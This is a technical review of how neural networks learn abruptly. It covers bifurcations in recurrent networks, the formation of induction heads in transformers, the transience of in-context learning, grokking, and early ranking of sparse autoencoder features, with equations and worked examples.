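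One of their theorems concerns a stable state that moves to infinity as an eigenvalue approaches 1. The simplest case is the update z → az + b, which has a fixed point at b/(1 − a). With b = 0.1, raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the fixed point from 1 to 10. Its derivative with respect to a rises from 10 to 1,000, so the gradient of the loss explodes.

In a second theorem, Eisenmann and colleagues state that the gradient with respect to every parameter vanishes when a stable state reaches the point where a ReLU unit switches on. In a one-unit network this holds only for the weights, because the derivative of the fixed point with respect to the constant offset b does not go to zero.

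They also wrote a search algorithm that finds a network's fixed points and cycles exactly, and used it to track them during training. In a network with two trainable parameters, cliffs in the loss coincided with the bifurcation curves. In a network with 272 parameters that was learning to imitate a recorded rodent neuron, they traced a jump in the loss to a bifurcation of the first kind. The network had already learned to produce realistic spikes when its activity diverged towards minus infinity.

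Generalised teacher forcing, a training method, can prevent exploding gradients. At each step it replaces the network's state with a weighted average of that state and one inferred from the data, with weight α on the inferred state. This multiplies any disturbance by a further 1 − α. If the weights can magnify a disturbance by a factor of at most 1.25 per step, any α above 0.2 prevents the explosion. These results explain why gradients can become extreme at a bifurcation, but not which parts of a task improve there.

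### From weights to activity

Hazelden and Shea-Brown address that question by reducing the effect of learning on the activity to fewer variables. They put the activity of every unit, at every time step and for every example, into one long list h. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of these activities with respect to the weights. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activity, one training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηJᵀg and, to first order, the activity by −ηJJᵀg.

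Near a bifurcation, one slow direction dominates J. Let x be the displacement from the fixed point along this direction and μ the distance of the control parameter from its critical value. For small x, each time step multiplies x by 1 + μ, so after t steps

x(t) = (1 + μ)ᵗ x(0)

dx(t)/dμ = t(1 + μ)ᵗ⁻¹ x(0)

Suppose x starts at 0.1. At μ = −0.1, the derivative peaks at 0.39 after about ten steps and then decays. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squares over all time steps, never exceeds 1.6. At μ = 0, the derivative grows by 0.1 at every step, and its norm is 57 over 100 steps and about 1,800 over 1,000. Over T steps, the squares add up to roughly x(0)²T³/3, so the norm grows as T^(3/2). This growth is an effect of critical slowing down, because the effects of a weight change accumulate when they decay slowly. Once a new attractor exists, motion towards it limits the growth.

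The approximation to J is a product of three factors:

J ≈ (dx/dμ ⊗ v) ∇μ

A change in the weights changes μ by an amount that depends on the gradient ∇μ. This alters how x changes over time, and x moves the activity along a fixed pattern v across the units. The symbol ⊗ means that every time step uses the same pattern v with a different strength. Changing any weight therefore has the same effect on the activity, apart from its size and sign.

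The fold, transcritical, pitchfork and flip bifurcations need only one direction. The Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete-time counterpart of the Hopf bifurcation, needs two because it creates a new cycle, which occupies a plane. It can occur here because the activity of a recurrent network, unlike gradient flow on a fixed loss, does not have to keep decreasing some function.

### The error bound, term by term

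Write G for the norm of dx/dμ over the whole trial. Hazelden and Shea-Brown prove that

relative error of J ≤ E + M₁/G + M₂/(mG)

- **E** measures how much the rest of the activity moves when x moves. The centre manifold is tangent to v at the fixed point, so E goes to zero as the activity stays closer to that point.
- **M₁/G** covers the direct effect of μ on the rest of the activity. M₁ is an upper limit on this effect.
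- **M₂/(mG)** covers weight changes that alter the activity without altering μ. M₂ limits their effect, and m is the smallest allowed value of the norm of ∇μ, so the term is large when the weights have little influence on the bifurcation.

For example, suppose E = 0.05, M₁ = 0.2, M₂ = 1 and m = 0.5. At μ = −0.1, where G = 1.6 as above, the bound is about 140 per cent, which is too large to be useful. At the bifurcation, where G = 57 over 100 steps, it is about 9 per cent.

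The bound requires the activity to stay near the fixed point, but for a pitchfork bifurcation, G is proportional to the starting displacement. Starting closer to the fixed point therefore reduces E but also weakens the dominant direction. The approximation is best when the activity starts fairly close to the fixed point and the trial is long. The theorem also assumes that M₁ and M₂ stay bounded as the network approaches the bifurcation. This needs checking in each network.

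### Five planted bifurcations

To test the approximation, Hazelden and Shea-Brown built networks of 32 tanh units, each with one of the five bifurcations. They spread the critical direction across all the units and coupled it weakly to the other directions. They then computed the full Jacobian with respect to all 1,056 weights and offsets, at 14 distances from the bifurcation and for five random seeds. The approximation used only the critical directions and the reduced equation, with nothing fitted to the full Jacobian.

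The table gives the averages at the closest distance. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that account for most of JJᵀ.

| Bifurcation | Predicted directions | Effective rank | Error in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | 1 | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Transcritical | 1 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Fold | 1 | 1.01 | 3.3% |
| Flip | 1 | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| New cycle | 2 | 2.08 | 7.5% |

This strongly supports the reduction under favourable conditions. Each network had a single bifurcation of known type, and all the other directions were stable. Hazelden and Shea-Brown ran the activity for 1,024 steps but kept only the last six, when the slow direction's effect had had the most time to build up. A loss that counts every step would give the other directions more weight.

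### One skill improves while another gets worse

If one direction dominates J, errors from all parts of a task have to act through it. Let φ stand for dx/dμ ⊗ v, the dominant change in the activity, and c for the squared length of ∇μ. For each subtask k, let aₖ be the inner product of φ with the gradient of that subtask's loss with respect to the activity. Let a be the sum of all the aₖ. Then, during gradient flow,

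dLₖ/dt ≈ −c aₖ a

A subtask improves if aₖ has the same sign as the total a, and gets worse if the signs are opposite. If aₖ is zero, the subtask's loss does not change to this order. The total loss falls at rate ca² unless a is zero.

Suppose that c = 0.01 and a network has two subtasks, one that requires fixed points and one that requires a cycle:

| a for fixed points | a for cycle | Total a | Rate of change, fixed-point loss | Rate of change, cycle loss |
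|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.0025 | −0.005 |

In the first row, the fixed-point subtask improves while the cycle gets worse. In the second, the two errors cancel, so learning along this direction stops although neither subtask is solved. In the third, the fixed-point error has shrunk enough that the cycle improves and the fixed points get slightly worse.

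An experiment could test the rule by reweighting the losses just before a bifurcation. This should reverse which subtask benefits. In the first row, for example, counting the cycle loss four times would change the total from 2 to −1, so the cycle would improve and the fixed points would get worse.

Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained a network on a task of this kind. Two groups of starting activities each had to settle at their own fixed point, while a third had to approach a cycle. Near step 8,800, the fixed-point loss dropped abruptly and the cycle loss rose. The effective rank of JJᵀ collapsed at about the same time and stayed low for much of the later training. The network eventually learned both skills, so it had enough capacity for them, but the cycle took far longer.

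The close predictions of loss changes mentioned earlier come from this task and this rule. Hazelden and Shea-Brown attribute the few large errors to other directions becoming important. The rule requires only that one direction be dominant, whatever the cause, so correct signs do not show that a bifurcation made it dominant. The evidence for a bifurcation comes from tracking the network's fixed points through training. They appeared and changed stability around the early drops in the loss.

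### Correcting the dominant directions

If a few directions cause the large swings in the loss, correcting the updates along those directions should be enough to remove them. Hazelden and Shea-Brown divided the update along each leading direction by a measure of that direction's sensitivity, plus a small constant for safety, and left the rest of the update unchanged. Correcting one direction did not remove the swings, but correcting three made the loss fall smoothly.

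The three corrected directions may be the one dominant direction of a fixed-point bifurcation and the two of a new cycle, but Hazelden and Shea-Brown did not check this. Correcting the leading directions would help with almost any badly scaled problem, so the experiment supports the practical value of the method more than the theory behind it.

### A network with 15 tasks

They also examined a network that had learned 15 tasks, including the task of remembering a point on a circle. They varied an input instead of the weights, moving it gradually from its response-period value to its memory-period value. The size of JJᵀ peaked at different input values for different tasks.

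They also computed the fixed points directly, but only for the memory task, one of the 15 tasks. The network had one stable fixed point at the response setting and a ring of fixed points near the memory setting. Activity neither grew nor decayed along the ring, so the position on it could store the point on the circle. JJᵀ peaked in the range of inputs where the fixed points changed. The measure can therefore locate a change in a trained network's activity, but the weights were fixed, so this does not test learning.

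### An interpretable variable without a date

The reduced variable meets the interpretability standard unusually well. In the single unit, raising w further above the pitchfork bifurcation at w = 1 moves the two attractors apart and makes the memory more robust. In larger networks, v is the pattern of activity along which the attractors separate, and a researcher can check which cue or answer each attractor represents.

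The task alone does not determine which kind of attractor will form. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes more than 35,000 trained networks that held short-term memories either by moving slowly through a region of activity or by following a cycle. Adding a period of time after the response could change which was more common. A researcher therefore has to identify the attractor in each network before naming the variable.

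The theory does not meet the predictive standard because it describes learning at a bifurcation without predicting when the bifurcation will happen. Near the bifurcation, the approximation implies that μ changes at the rate −ca. This rate alone does not give the time remaining, because a and c change during training and their values come from measurements on the current network. The approximation is also poor while the bifurcation is still far away, when a forecast would be most useful.

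Learning can be reduced further in linear networks. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) reduces it to a two-neuron model that reproduces how the important eigenvalues of a 250-neuron network move during training. Its results are less complete when the task involves several timescales. For nonlinear networks, *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) derives how the activity of a large random network changes during slow learning driven by feedback, which is a step towards working out when such transitions happen.

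Hazelden and Shea-Brown say that the approximation weakens when bifurcations lie close together, when the critical direction interacts strongly with the others, or when inputs drive the change. They also warn that a collapse in rank is not by itself proof that a bifurcation has occurred. For example, before Hazelden and colleagues trained their network with standard starting weights, three patterns over time and examples already accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the part of JJᵀ that comes directly from the activity. No learned bifurcation could have caused this low rank, which came from the simplicity of the activity itself.

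### What carries over to transformers

The Jacobian and the sign rule also apply to other architectures, since neither requires a recurrent network. Hazelden and colleagues proved that JJᵀ has the same general structure in any model whose weights act by matrix multiplication, and checked this in language models with up to 410 million parameters. If one direction dominates the Jacobian of a transformer, subtasks should help or harm each other according to the same sign rule. But the cause of that dominance may differ from the cause in a recurrent network. In a small attention layer, Hazelden and colleagues found few dominant patterns over time when the input had few dimensions, and more when they enriched the input, with no fixed point losing stability.

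The bifurcation theory does not apply directly to an ordinary transformer, which passes its activity through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. There is no single repeated update whose fixed point could lose stability, and the growth of order T^(3/2) depends on that repetition. A language model does feed its output back as input when it generates text, but standard pretraining scores its prediction of each next token in a given text without running this loop.

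A transformer also does not need an attractor to remember an earlier token, because attention can look it up directly. In the one-variable model of Dinc and colleagues, when the loss is averaged over the trial, the largest workable learning rate is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the delay, so doubling the delay divides that rate by 16. They predict that attention-based models may not follow this law.

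Looped transformers are a closer match because they apply the same block of layers many times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) notes that their states approach fixed points as the number of passes grows. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each layer in the loop often settles at its own fixed point, so the activity repeats the same sequence of states on every pass. According to *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), whether such fixed points are stable depends on where the model feeds the original input back in and how it normalises its activity. A direct test of the theory would track the eigenvalues of the repeated block at these fixed points during training and check whether one reaches the stability limit when the loss drops.

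## Predicting when an induction head forms

After the tokens A B C A, a transformer circuit called an induction head finds the earlier A and predicts that B will follow again. This circuit forms so abruptly that researchers often call the event a phase transition, although an ordinary transformer has no repeated update whose fixed point could lose stability.

The circuit needs attention heads in two layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so in the sequence A B … A, the position of B also holds information about A. The induction head in the later layer matches the second A with this information, attends to B and copies it to the output.

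Induction heads became the standard case of sudden formation partly because they are easy to detect. A researcher can repeat a random sequence in any language model's input and check where each head attends during the second copy. Barez and colleagues report that in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text.

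This timing does not show that the heads caused the improvement, and removing a head from the finished model shows only that the model depends on it once trained. Olsson and colleagues therefore also changed the architecture. They built the previous-token step into the attention computation so that the circuit could form within a single layer.

### Nineteen numbers instead of thousands

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reduces the formation of an induction head to a few variables. The model reads N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. Items, labels and position markers are random vectors of D numbers, redrawn for each sequence, so the model cannot memorise which label belongs to which item.

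The model has two attention layers and a linear output layer. Each attention layer has one head, which uses a single matrix instead of separate query and key matrices and has no value weights. Each attention layer appends its output to its input instead of adding them. The model has 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32.

Muşat and colleagues proved that, under three assumptions, only 19 numbers change during training: all weights start at zero, each step uses the exact average gradient over all possible data, and the data distribution stays the same when all the items and labels are rotated together or when the position markers are rotated.

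The proof works through each matrix block by block. In a block that compares items with items, rotating the data by a matrix E turns the average gradient A into EᵀAE. The rotation does not change the data distribution, so it cannot change the average gradient either. Only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy A = EᵀAE for every rotation, so this gradient has only one free number.

A block that compares items with positions must be zero, because reversing the sign of every position marker would reverse the sign of the block's gradient. Blocks that compare positions with positions have two free numbers, since a fixed rule links each label's position marker to its item's. In total, the first layer has 3 free numbers, the second has 12 and the output layer has 4. Zero weights have this structure, and every training step preserves it.

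The 19-dimensional subspace is exactly invariant, however far the weights move from their starting values. It is not a centre manifold, which would require a fixed point with a critical direction. Zero weights are not a fixed point here, as the equations below show. The theorem also does not guarantee that the subspace attracts nearby states, so it does not establish what happens when training starts from small random weights.

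### The three numbers that form the head

Three of the 19 numbers become much larger than the others during training, and each controls one operation of the circuit:

- **α** controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, in the first layer.
- **β** controls how strongly the final item attends to a label whose recorded item matches it, in the second layer.
- **γ** controls how strongly the output layer copies the label that the second layer retrieved.

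Muşat and colleagues then trained only these three numbers and held the other 16 at zero. The loss followed nearly the same course and dropped slightly earlier, so the reduction passes the earlier test of training only the reduced variables. However, the three-dimensional subspace is not invariant. The other 16 numbers also move in the full model, so the evidence that they hardly matter is experimental.

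To derive the equations of motion, Muşat and colleagues assumed that all the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and that the final item always repeats the last pair's item. Let p be the share of attention that the correct label gives to its own item in the first layer, and let s measure how strongly the final item favours the correct label in the second:

p = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

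s = e^(βp)

The final item then gives the correct label a share s/r of its attention, where r = s + 2N − 1. Gradient flow gives

dγ/dt = 2s/r − 2γ(s² + 2N − 1)/r²

dβ/dt = 2(2N − 1)sp × (γ/r² − γ²(s − 1)/r³)

dα/dt = β(1 − p) × dβ/dt

At zero weights, γ grows at rate 1/N while α and β stand still.

### Why the wait grows as the square of the context length

γ grows first because uniform attention already helps a little. The average of all 2N tokens in the context contains the correct label, so copying a little of this average lowers the loss. The label makes up only 1/(2N) of the average, which is why γ takes a time proportional to N to reach ½.

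β can grow once γ is positive. The untrained first layer gives each label a faint record of its item, with a weight of about 1/(2N). This record is diluted again in the second layer's average, so β grows only at a rate of about 1/(2N²).

α grows last. Its rate is β(1 − p) times that of β, so it falls behind β while β is below 1. Muşat and colleagues turned this argument into a proof by bounding each rate from above and below. They count the head as formed when all three numbers exceed ½, and the time this takes grows as N².

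The equations also give the constant. For long contexts, γ settles near 1 long before β has moved far, and the equation for α then gives α ≈ β²/2. This leaves a single equation,

dβ/dt ≈ e^(β²/2) / (2N²)

whose solution runs away at t = √(2π)N², or about 2.5N². Solving the three full equations numerically for N = 16 gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | γ reaches ½ |
| 260 | β reaches ½ |
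| 450 | α reaches ½ |
| 600–630 | The loss falls from 0.94 to below 0.3 |

At t = 450, when the head counts as formed, 3.3 per cent of the final item's attention is on the correct label, up from 3.1 per cent at the start. The ½ threshold is therefore reached well before the head works. The quadratic law still holds because the loss also drops at a time proportional to N².

A small gradient pushes β forward throughout this plateau, so training leaves zero weights in a finite time, whereas training that starts exactly at one of the saddles in earlier sections never leaves it. Using ever smaller random initial weights would therefore not keep lengthening this plateau.

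That conclusion depends on merging the query and key matrices. A standard attention layer keeps them separate, and their weights first affect the output at fourth order. If both matrices started at exactly zero, they would never grow, because each one's gradient is proportional to the other. Muşat and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on 8 pairs and found the same three operations in its weights, but did not measure how the induction head's formation time depends on N.

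They checked the quadratic law in the simplified model under the assumptions of the proof, letting only the three numbers change and using a lower threshold of 0.1 for α and β. The measured times followed the predicted curve. This supports the derivation but does not test whether the law holds in other models.

### Clamping parts of the circuit

An earlier experiment also found three interacting parts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on two image–label pairs followed by a third image from one of the same two classes, with random labels in each sequence. The loss first levelled off when the network split its guess between the two labels in the context, which matches the stage where only γ has grown. The loss then dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

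To find out which parts caused the delay, Singh and colleagues used clamping. They fixed some of the network's activations at their ideal values from the first training step and let the network learn the rest. Supplying only the previous-token attention pattern barely changed the loss curve. When they supplied everything the first layer does, the sudden drop took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

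Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact. One records the previous token, one matches the current token against these records, and one copies the label to the output. These correspond closely to α, β and γ. They illustrate the interaction with a toy model that learns the product of three vectors. The toy model's loss has a saddle, and training plateaus near it. Clamping one vector shortens the plateau, and clamping two removes it, so that the loss decays exponentially.

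The toy model predicts a different plateau from the equations of Muşat and colleagues. In the toy model, no vector can lower the loss while the other two are zero, so smaller initial values make the plateau longer, whereas in the equations γ can grow alone. The equations also predict that fixing α at a high value would shorten the plateau from order N² to order N. Singh and colleagues used only two pairs, too few to distinguish these laws, but repeating their clamping experiment with longer contexts would test the prediction.

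Clamping also explained why some tasks take longer to learn. Increasing the number of image classes slowed the matching subcircuit but not the copying one, and increasing the number of labels did the opposite. The three equations contain neither number, so they cannot predict these delays.

In the full network, several induction heads formed and their effects added up. Each second-layer head could learn the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together. A single β therefore leaves out the speedup from several heads learning together.

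### A law for language models

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a rule that works on natural text. They gave the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, and measured how strongly the best head attends from each token in the copy to the token after its earlier occurrence. They fitted three straight segments to this score over training and took the first bend as the formation point.

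The number of updates U before this point depends on the batch size B, the number of sequences per update, and on the context size C, the number of tokens per sequence:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The number of training tokens is UBC, which is proportional to B^0.63 C^0.38. With larger batches or longer contexts, the induction head therefore forms after fewer updates but more tokens.

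Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size had no significant effect (p = 0.97). The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, but this overstates the law's accuracy because both counts contain the factor BC. When they held out a fifth of the models at a time, the law explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance in the held-out formation points.

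The effect of batch size also seems to level off. In runs with a context of 1,024 tokens, induction heads took about 3,200 updates to form at a batch size of 16, 970 at 128 and 810 at 512. From 128 to 512, the number of updates fell by 16 per cent, while the law predicts a fall of 40 per cent. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that increasing the batch size stops helping once batches give a good estimate of the gradient.

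The law has no term for the learning rate, and all the models trained for the study used the same rate. Halving the learning rate more than doubled a related interval in Howe's experiments, so the constant e^13.26 may hold only for similar training settings.

Aoyama and colleagues tested whether induction heads form at all, using generated text in which they controlled two probabilities. The frequency F is the chance that a token has already appeared in the context, and the reliability R is the chance that a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, induction heads formed when R exceeded roughly 0.156 F^(−0.378), or about 0.2 for F = 0.5.

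This boundary looks like a bifurcation between runs, with repetition as the control parameter. However, the models trained on only a billion tokens, so some of the networks without induction heads may have needed more training. Continuing the runs just below the boundary would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Steady growth or a rare event

An induction head might form suddenly because of a sudden event in training, such as an unusual batch of data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for such a cause by estimating how much each training sample contributed to an induction head's score. They studied Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million weights.

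The top 10 per cent of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code, which fits the importance of repetition in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments. But the influential samples were spread evenly over the analysed stretch of training, including the steps before and after the heads formed.

Chen, Luo and Pan then retrained the models with altered data. Removing the influential samples delayed the heads and duplicating them made the heads form earlier, while removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect. Influential samples from earlier or later in training worked as well as those from the formation window. They conclude that progress accumulates steadily until it reaches a critical threshold. In the equations for α, β and γ, however, β can grow under a constant data distribution for most of the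 run before the loss drops, so no threshold is necessary.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes instead that formation is a rare random event. On this account, the last missing parts of a circuit must align at the same moment, which becomes exponentially less likely with each extra missing part. Dong uses the theory of noise-driven escape and relies on an assumption about how thoroughly training explores its surroundings, but states that this assumption is unproved for transformers.

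The timing of a rare event of this kind should vary widely between runs. If waiting times were exponentially distributed, their base-10 logarithm would have a standard deviation of about 0.56. Aoyama and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.008 and 0.064 across three random seeds. Three seeds are few, but such regular timing is hard to reconcile with a single lucky event. Dong also concludes that real circuits do not form by blind search, based on estimates that each missing part slows formation by a factor of only about 1.3 in real language models, compared with about 6 in one of the artificial tasks.

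Dong's forecast may be useful even if this explanation is wrong. It uses the growth of previous-token attention to predict when induction will appear. Dong fitted the constants on five Pythia models, froze them, and then predicted the formation time in six other models with a median error of 5 per cent. Different ways of defining the formation time gave median errors between 4.4 and 13 per cent.

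### Opposite predictions for longer contexts

The two scaling laws seem to contradict each other. This table shows what happens to the formation time when one quantity doubles and the others stay fixed:

| Change | Muşat and colleagues | Aoyama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Context length, time in updates | × 4 | × 0.65 |
| Context length, time in tokens | × 8 | × 1.3 |
| Batch size, time in updates | No prediction | × 0.77 |
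| Model size | No effect | No significant effect |

Much of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. Muşat and colleagues score only the last token, so extra pairs add distractors but nothing more to predict. A language model predicts every token, so a longer context provides more training signal per update and more repeated pairs of tokens. It also adds distractors, but Aoyama and colleagues think the extra signal and repetition outweigh them in their experiments. They note that Zucchet and colleagues, who used an artificial recall task, also found later formation with longer contexts.

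An experiment on text could separate these effects by adding distractors while keeping the number of scored tokens and the rate of repetition fixed. The equations predict that the added distractors would make the induction head form later. They make no prediction about batch size because they assume the exact average gradient, which has no sampling noise.

The agreement between the simplified model and the language models on model size is weaker than it looks. D drops out of the simplified model because of the symmetry. The language-model result is empirical and covers only networks with at least eight heads per layer, and Singh and colleagues found that cutting the second layer from eight heads to one slowed learning.

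Formation times also depend on which part of the process a researcher measures. For Pythia's batch and context sizes, the law of Aoyama and colleagues predicts the first bend in the score at about 0.8 billion tokens. Chen, Luo and Pan used a formation window at about 3 billion tokens for one experiment. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the circuit reaches its final number of heads within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens in three models with about a billion active weights or more. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are predicting the onset, the steep rise or the finished circuit.

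### When the same heads start doing something else

In-context learning can disappear after it forms. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues used a task like their earlier one, except that each image class kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore get the label from the context or store it in its weights.

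The network first learned to read labels from the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it gradually switched to a hybrid strategy. It output the label it had memorised for the image, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the context.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second-layer weights in earlier checkpoints with those from the end of training, every checkpoint after the initial plateau behaved as it had before. The change was in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own instead.

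The two strategies compete for the first layer but share the second. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own, and needed the slow development of the hybrid strategy to help build the shared layer. They reproduced this cooperation and competition in a minimal mathematical model. Based on the model, they tried to reduce the network's long-term preference for the hybrid strategy by using the same image in the context and as the query, and in-context learning persisted.

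The Lotka–Volterra equations for small weights would not capture this if the overlap between the two strategies were fixed, because the strategies would then either help or hinder each other throughout. The result also complicates the interpretation of β, because strong matching in the second layer is part of an induction head only while the first layer records previous tokens. A researcher who tracked only the second layer would miss the change of strategy.

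### Interpretation and timing in different models

The variables α, β and γ are unusually easy to interpret because each is the strength of one operation in the circuit. The symmetry argument narrows the search to 19 candidates before training starts, although the final choice of three came from looking at trained weights. The equations predict the whole course of learning from N alone. The variables meet both standards, but only in the simplified model.

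The law of Aoyama and colleagues predicts, before training, when induction heads will form in real language models. It has no variable that tracks the circuit, so it cannot predict the effect of clamping a subcircuit or changing the starting weights. The starting weights matter in practice. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), models that started from weights already trained on a small amount of English formed induction heads earlier than models trained from scratch.

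The starting weights also affected where the heads formed. Three runs that started from the same English-trained weights but used different random seeds formed their induction heads in largely the same places. The scores of individual heads had an average correlation of 0.97 between these runs, compared with 0.01 for the models trained from scratch. Neither scaling law predicts which head will become an induction head, so a researcher who wants to watch the circuit form still has to monitor every head.

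## Predicting delayed generalisation and the formation of features

Grokking is generalisation that comes suddenly, long after a network has fitted its training examples. Alethea Power and colleagues named the effect in 2022 after finding it in small networks that learned arithmetic tables. The delay is hard to predict from the usual training curves, because training loss is already close to zero and accuracy on new examples stays near chance.

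*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) gives an extreme example of delayed generalisation. The network learned to combine any two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, training on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible pairs. All 20 runs fitted their training pairs by step 400, but the median run did not reach 95 per cent accuracy on the other pairs until step 64,050.

A forecast needs something measurable that changes before the network generalises. Yang uses the cluster model described earlier as a probe, fitting it to the network's activations during training.

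### When the cluster centres separate

This probe has several cluster centres and one precision β, the inverse of each cluster's variance. The centres coincide while β is small, and a case with two centres shows when this symmetric state becomes unstable.

Take activations z along one direction, with mean zero and variance σ², and put the centres at x and −x. The probe's loss is the average negative log probability of the activations. Leaving out terms that do not contain x, it is

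βx²/2 − average of ln cosh(βxz)

For small arguments, ln cosh(a) is about a²/2 − a⁴/12. With m for the average of z⁴, the loss becomes

(β/2)(1 − βσ²)x² + (β⁴m/12)x⁴

The x² term changes sign at β = 1/σ². Moving the centres apart raises the loss below this precision and lowers it above. With many directions, the one with the largest variance reaches its threshold first as β increases, so the critical precision β_c is 1 divided by the largest variance of the activations.

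Gradient flow on the two centres gives, near the threshold,

dx/dt ≈ (β − β_c)x/2 − (β⁴m/6)x³

Rescaling time turns this into Yang's pitchfork equation, without the noise term that Yang adds. The cubic coefficient is always negative here, so the centres separate gradually. But Yang's probe has ten centres, and with three or more, the symmetry no longer rules out a quadratic term. This term appears whenever the activations are skewed along the critical direction, and it can make the separation abrupt without changing the threshold.

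The precision β can cross the threshold β_c even when the activations form no clusters. While all the centres coincide, the best-fitting β is 1 divided by the average variance over all directions. This exceeds β_c whenever the activations vary more in some directions than in others, as they do in a single elongated cloud. In one layer of a language model, Yang found that the largest variance was about 380 times the average, and the β of a probe attached there was above the threshold from the start. In the other experiments, Yang deliberately started β below the threshold, at about 0.08, so the time of the crossing depends partly on this starting value and on the probe's own learning rate.

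### Thousands of steps after the crossing

Yang trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97 on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, using the full training set at every step. With a weight decay of 1, the probe crossed its threshold at step 37, the network fitted its training pairs at about step 253, and it generalised near step 8,900.

In Yang's account, the crossing turns the symmetric state into a saddle, and the network waits near it until weight decay drives it away. Yang varied the weight decay γ, with three seeds at each value, and fitted a power law in which the delay is proportional to γ^(−1.23):

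| Weight decay | Step of generalisation | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 9,047 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 14,006 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 21,152 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 39,554 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 65,006 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 151,987 |
| 0 | None within 50,000 | Never |

The power law fits much better than the exponential that Yang derived for escape over a barrier. Yang calls the fit empirical and does not claim that the bifurcation theory predicts it. Its stated accuracy is about 10 per cent, but it misses by 26 per cent at a weight decay of 0.2. The runs without weight decay stopped at step 50,000, well before the runs at 0.1 and 0.2 generalised, so we cannot tell from them whether generalisation without weight decay is very late or never happens.

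The main difficulty is that the bifurcation occurs in the probe, which does not influence training. The saddle is a state of the cluster centres, and the derivation does not show that the network's weights are near a saddle. Yang also dates the escape using a different quantity, the spread of activations within each answer class compared with the spread between classes. This quantity does not appear in the pitchfork equation, and calculating it requires knowing the correct answers.

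The crossing does not predict which runs will generalise either. It happened between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs of the main comparison, including the three without weight decay. Those three ended with β more than 400 times its critical value, the highest ratio of all, but their accuracy on new pairs stayed at about 1 per cent. When Yang trained on half of the pairs instead of 30 per cent, the crossing came later, at step 54, but generalisation took about a seventh as many steps, coming at step 1,250. The entropy measure in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* has the same problem, as it fell well below its critical value in a simple feedforward network that never generalised.

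Yang's appendix tries to connect the two by adding weight decay to the pitchfork equation. A small separation then grows at a rate (β − β_c) + kγ, where k is a constant. This gives a power law in γ only if kγ is much larger than β − β_c, and the probe's instability then contributes almost nothing to the delay. Without weight decay the rate is still positive, so the equation predicts a finite delay, whereas Yang infers an endless one.

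### Ranking an autoencoder's features early

The second half of Yang's theory concerns individual features. A language model's activations mix many features, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original vector from the list. Researchers hope that each number in the list stands for one interpretable feature.

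Yang trained such an autoencoder for 20,000 steps on one layer of a Pythia language model with 160 million weights. The autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which 64 were active on each token. To measure how readable a feature was, Yang took the 100 tokens that activated it most and calculated what share had the group's most common part of speech. This share, the feature's purity, is 1 for a feature that responds only to verbs, while 100 randomly chosen tokens give about 0.22.

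Yang ranked the features by purity at step 1,000, 5 per cent of the way through training. The top tenth ended with an average purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth with 0.47. Yang calls this a feature lottery because, in the theory, each feature takes one of a shared set of unstable directions at the bifurcation, and small random differences determine which.

The early ranking is useful, but the fairest comparison is with a group of features chosen without it, which averaged 0.58 in the one seed Yang reports. The rank correlation between early and final purity also rose gradually:

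| Training step | Correlation with final purity |
|---|---|
| 46 | 0.03 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

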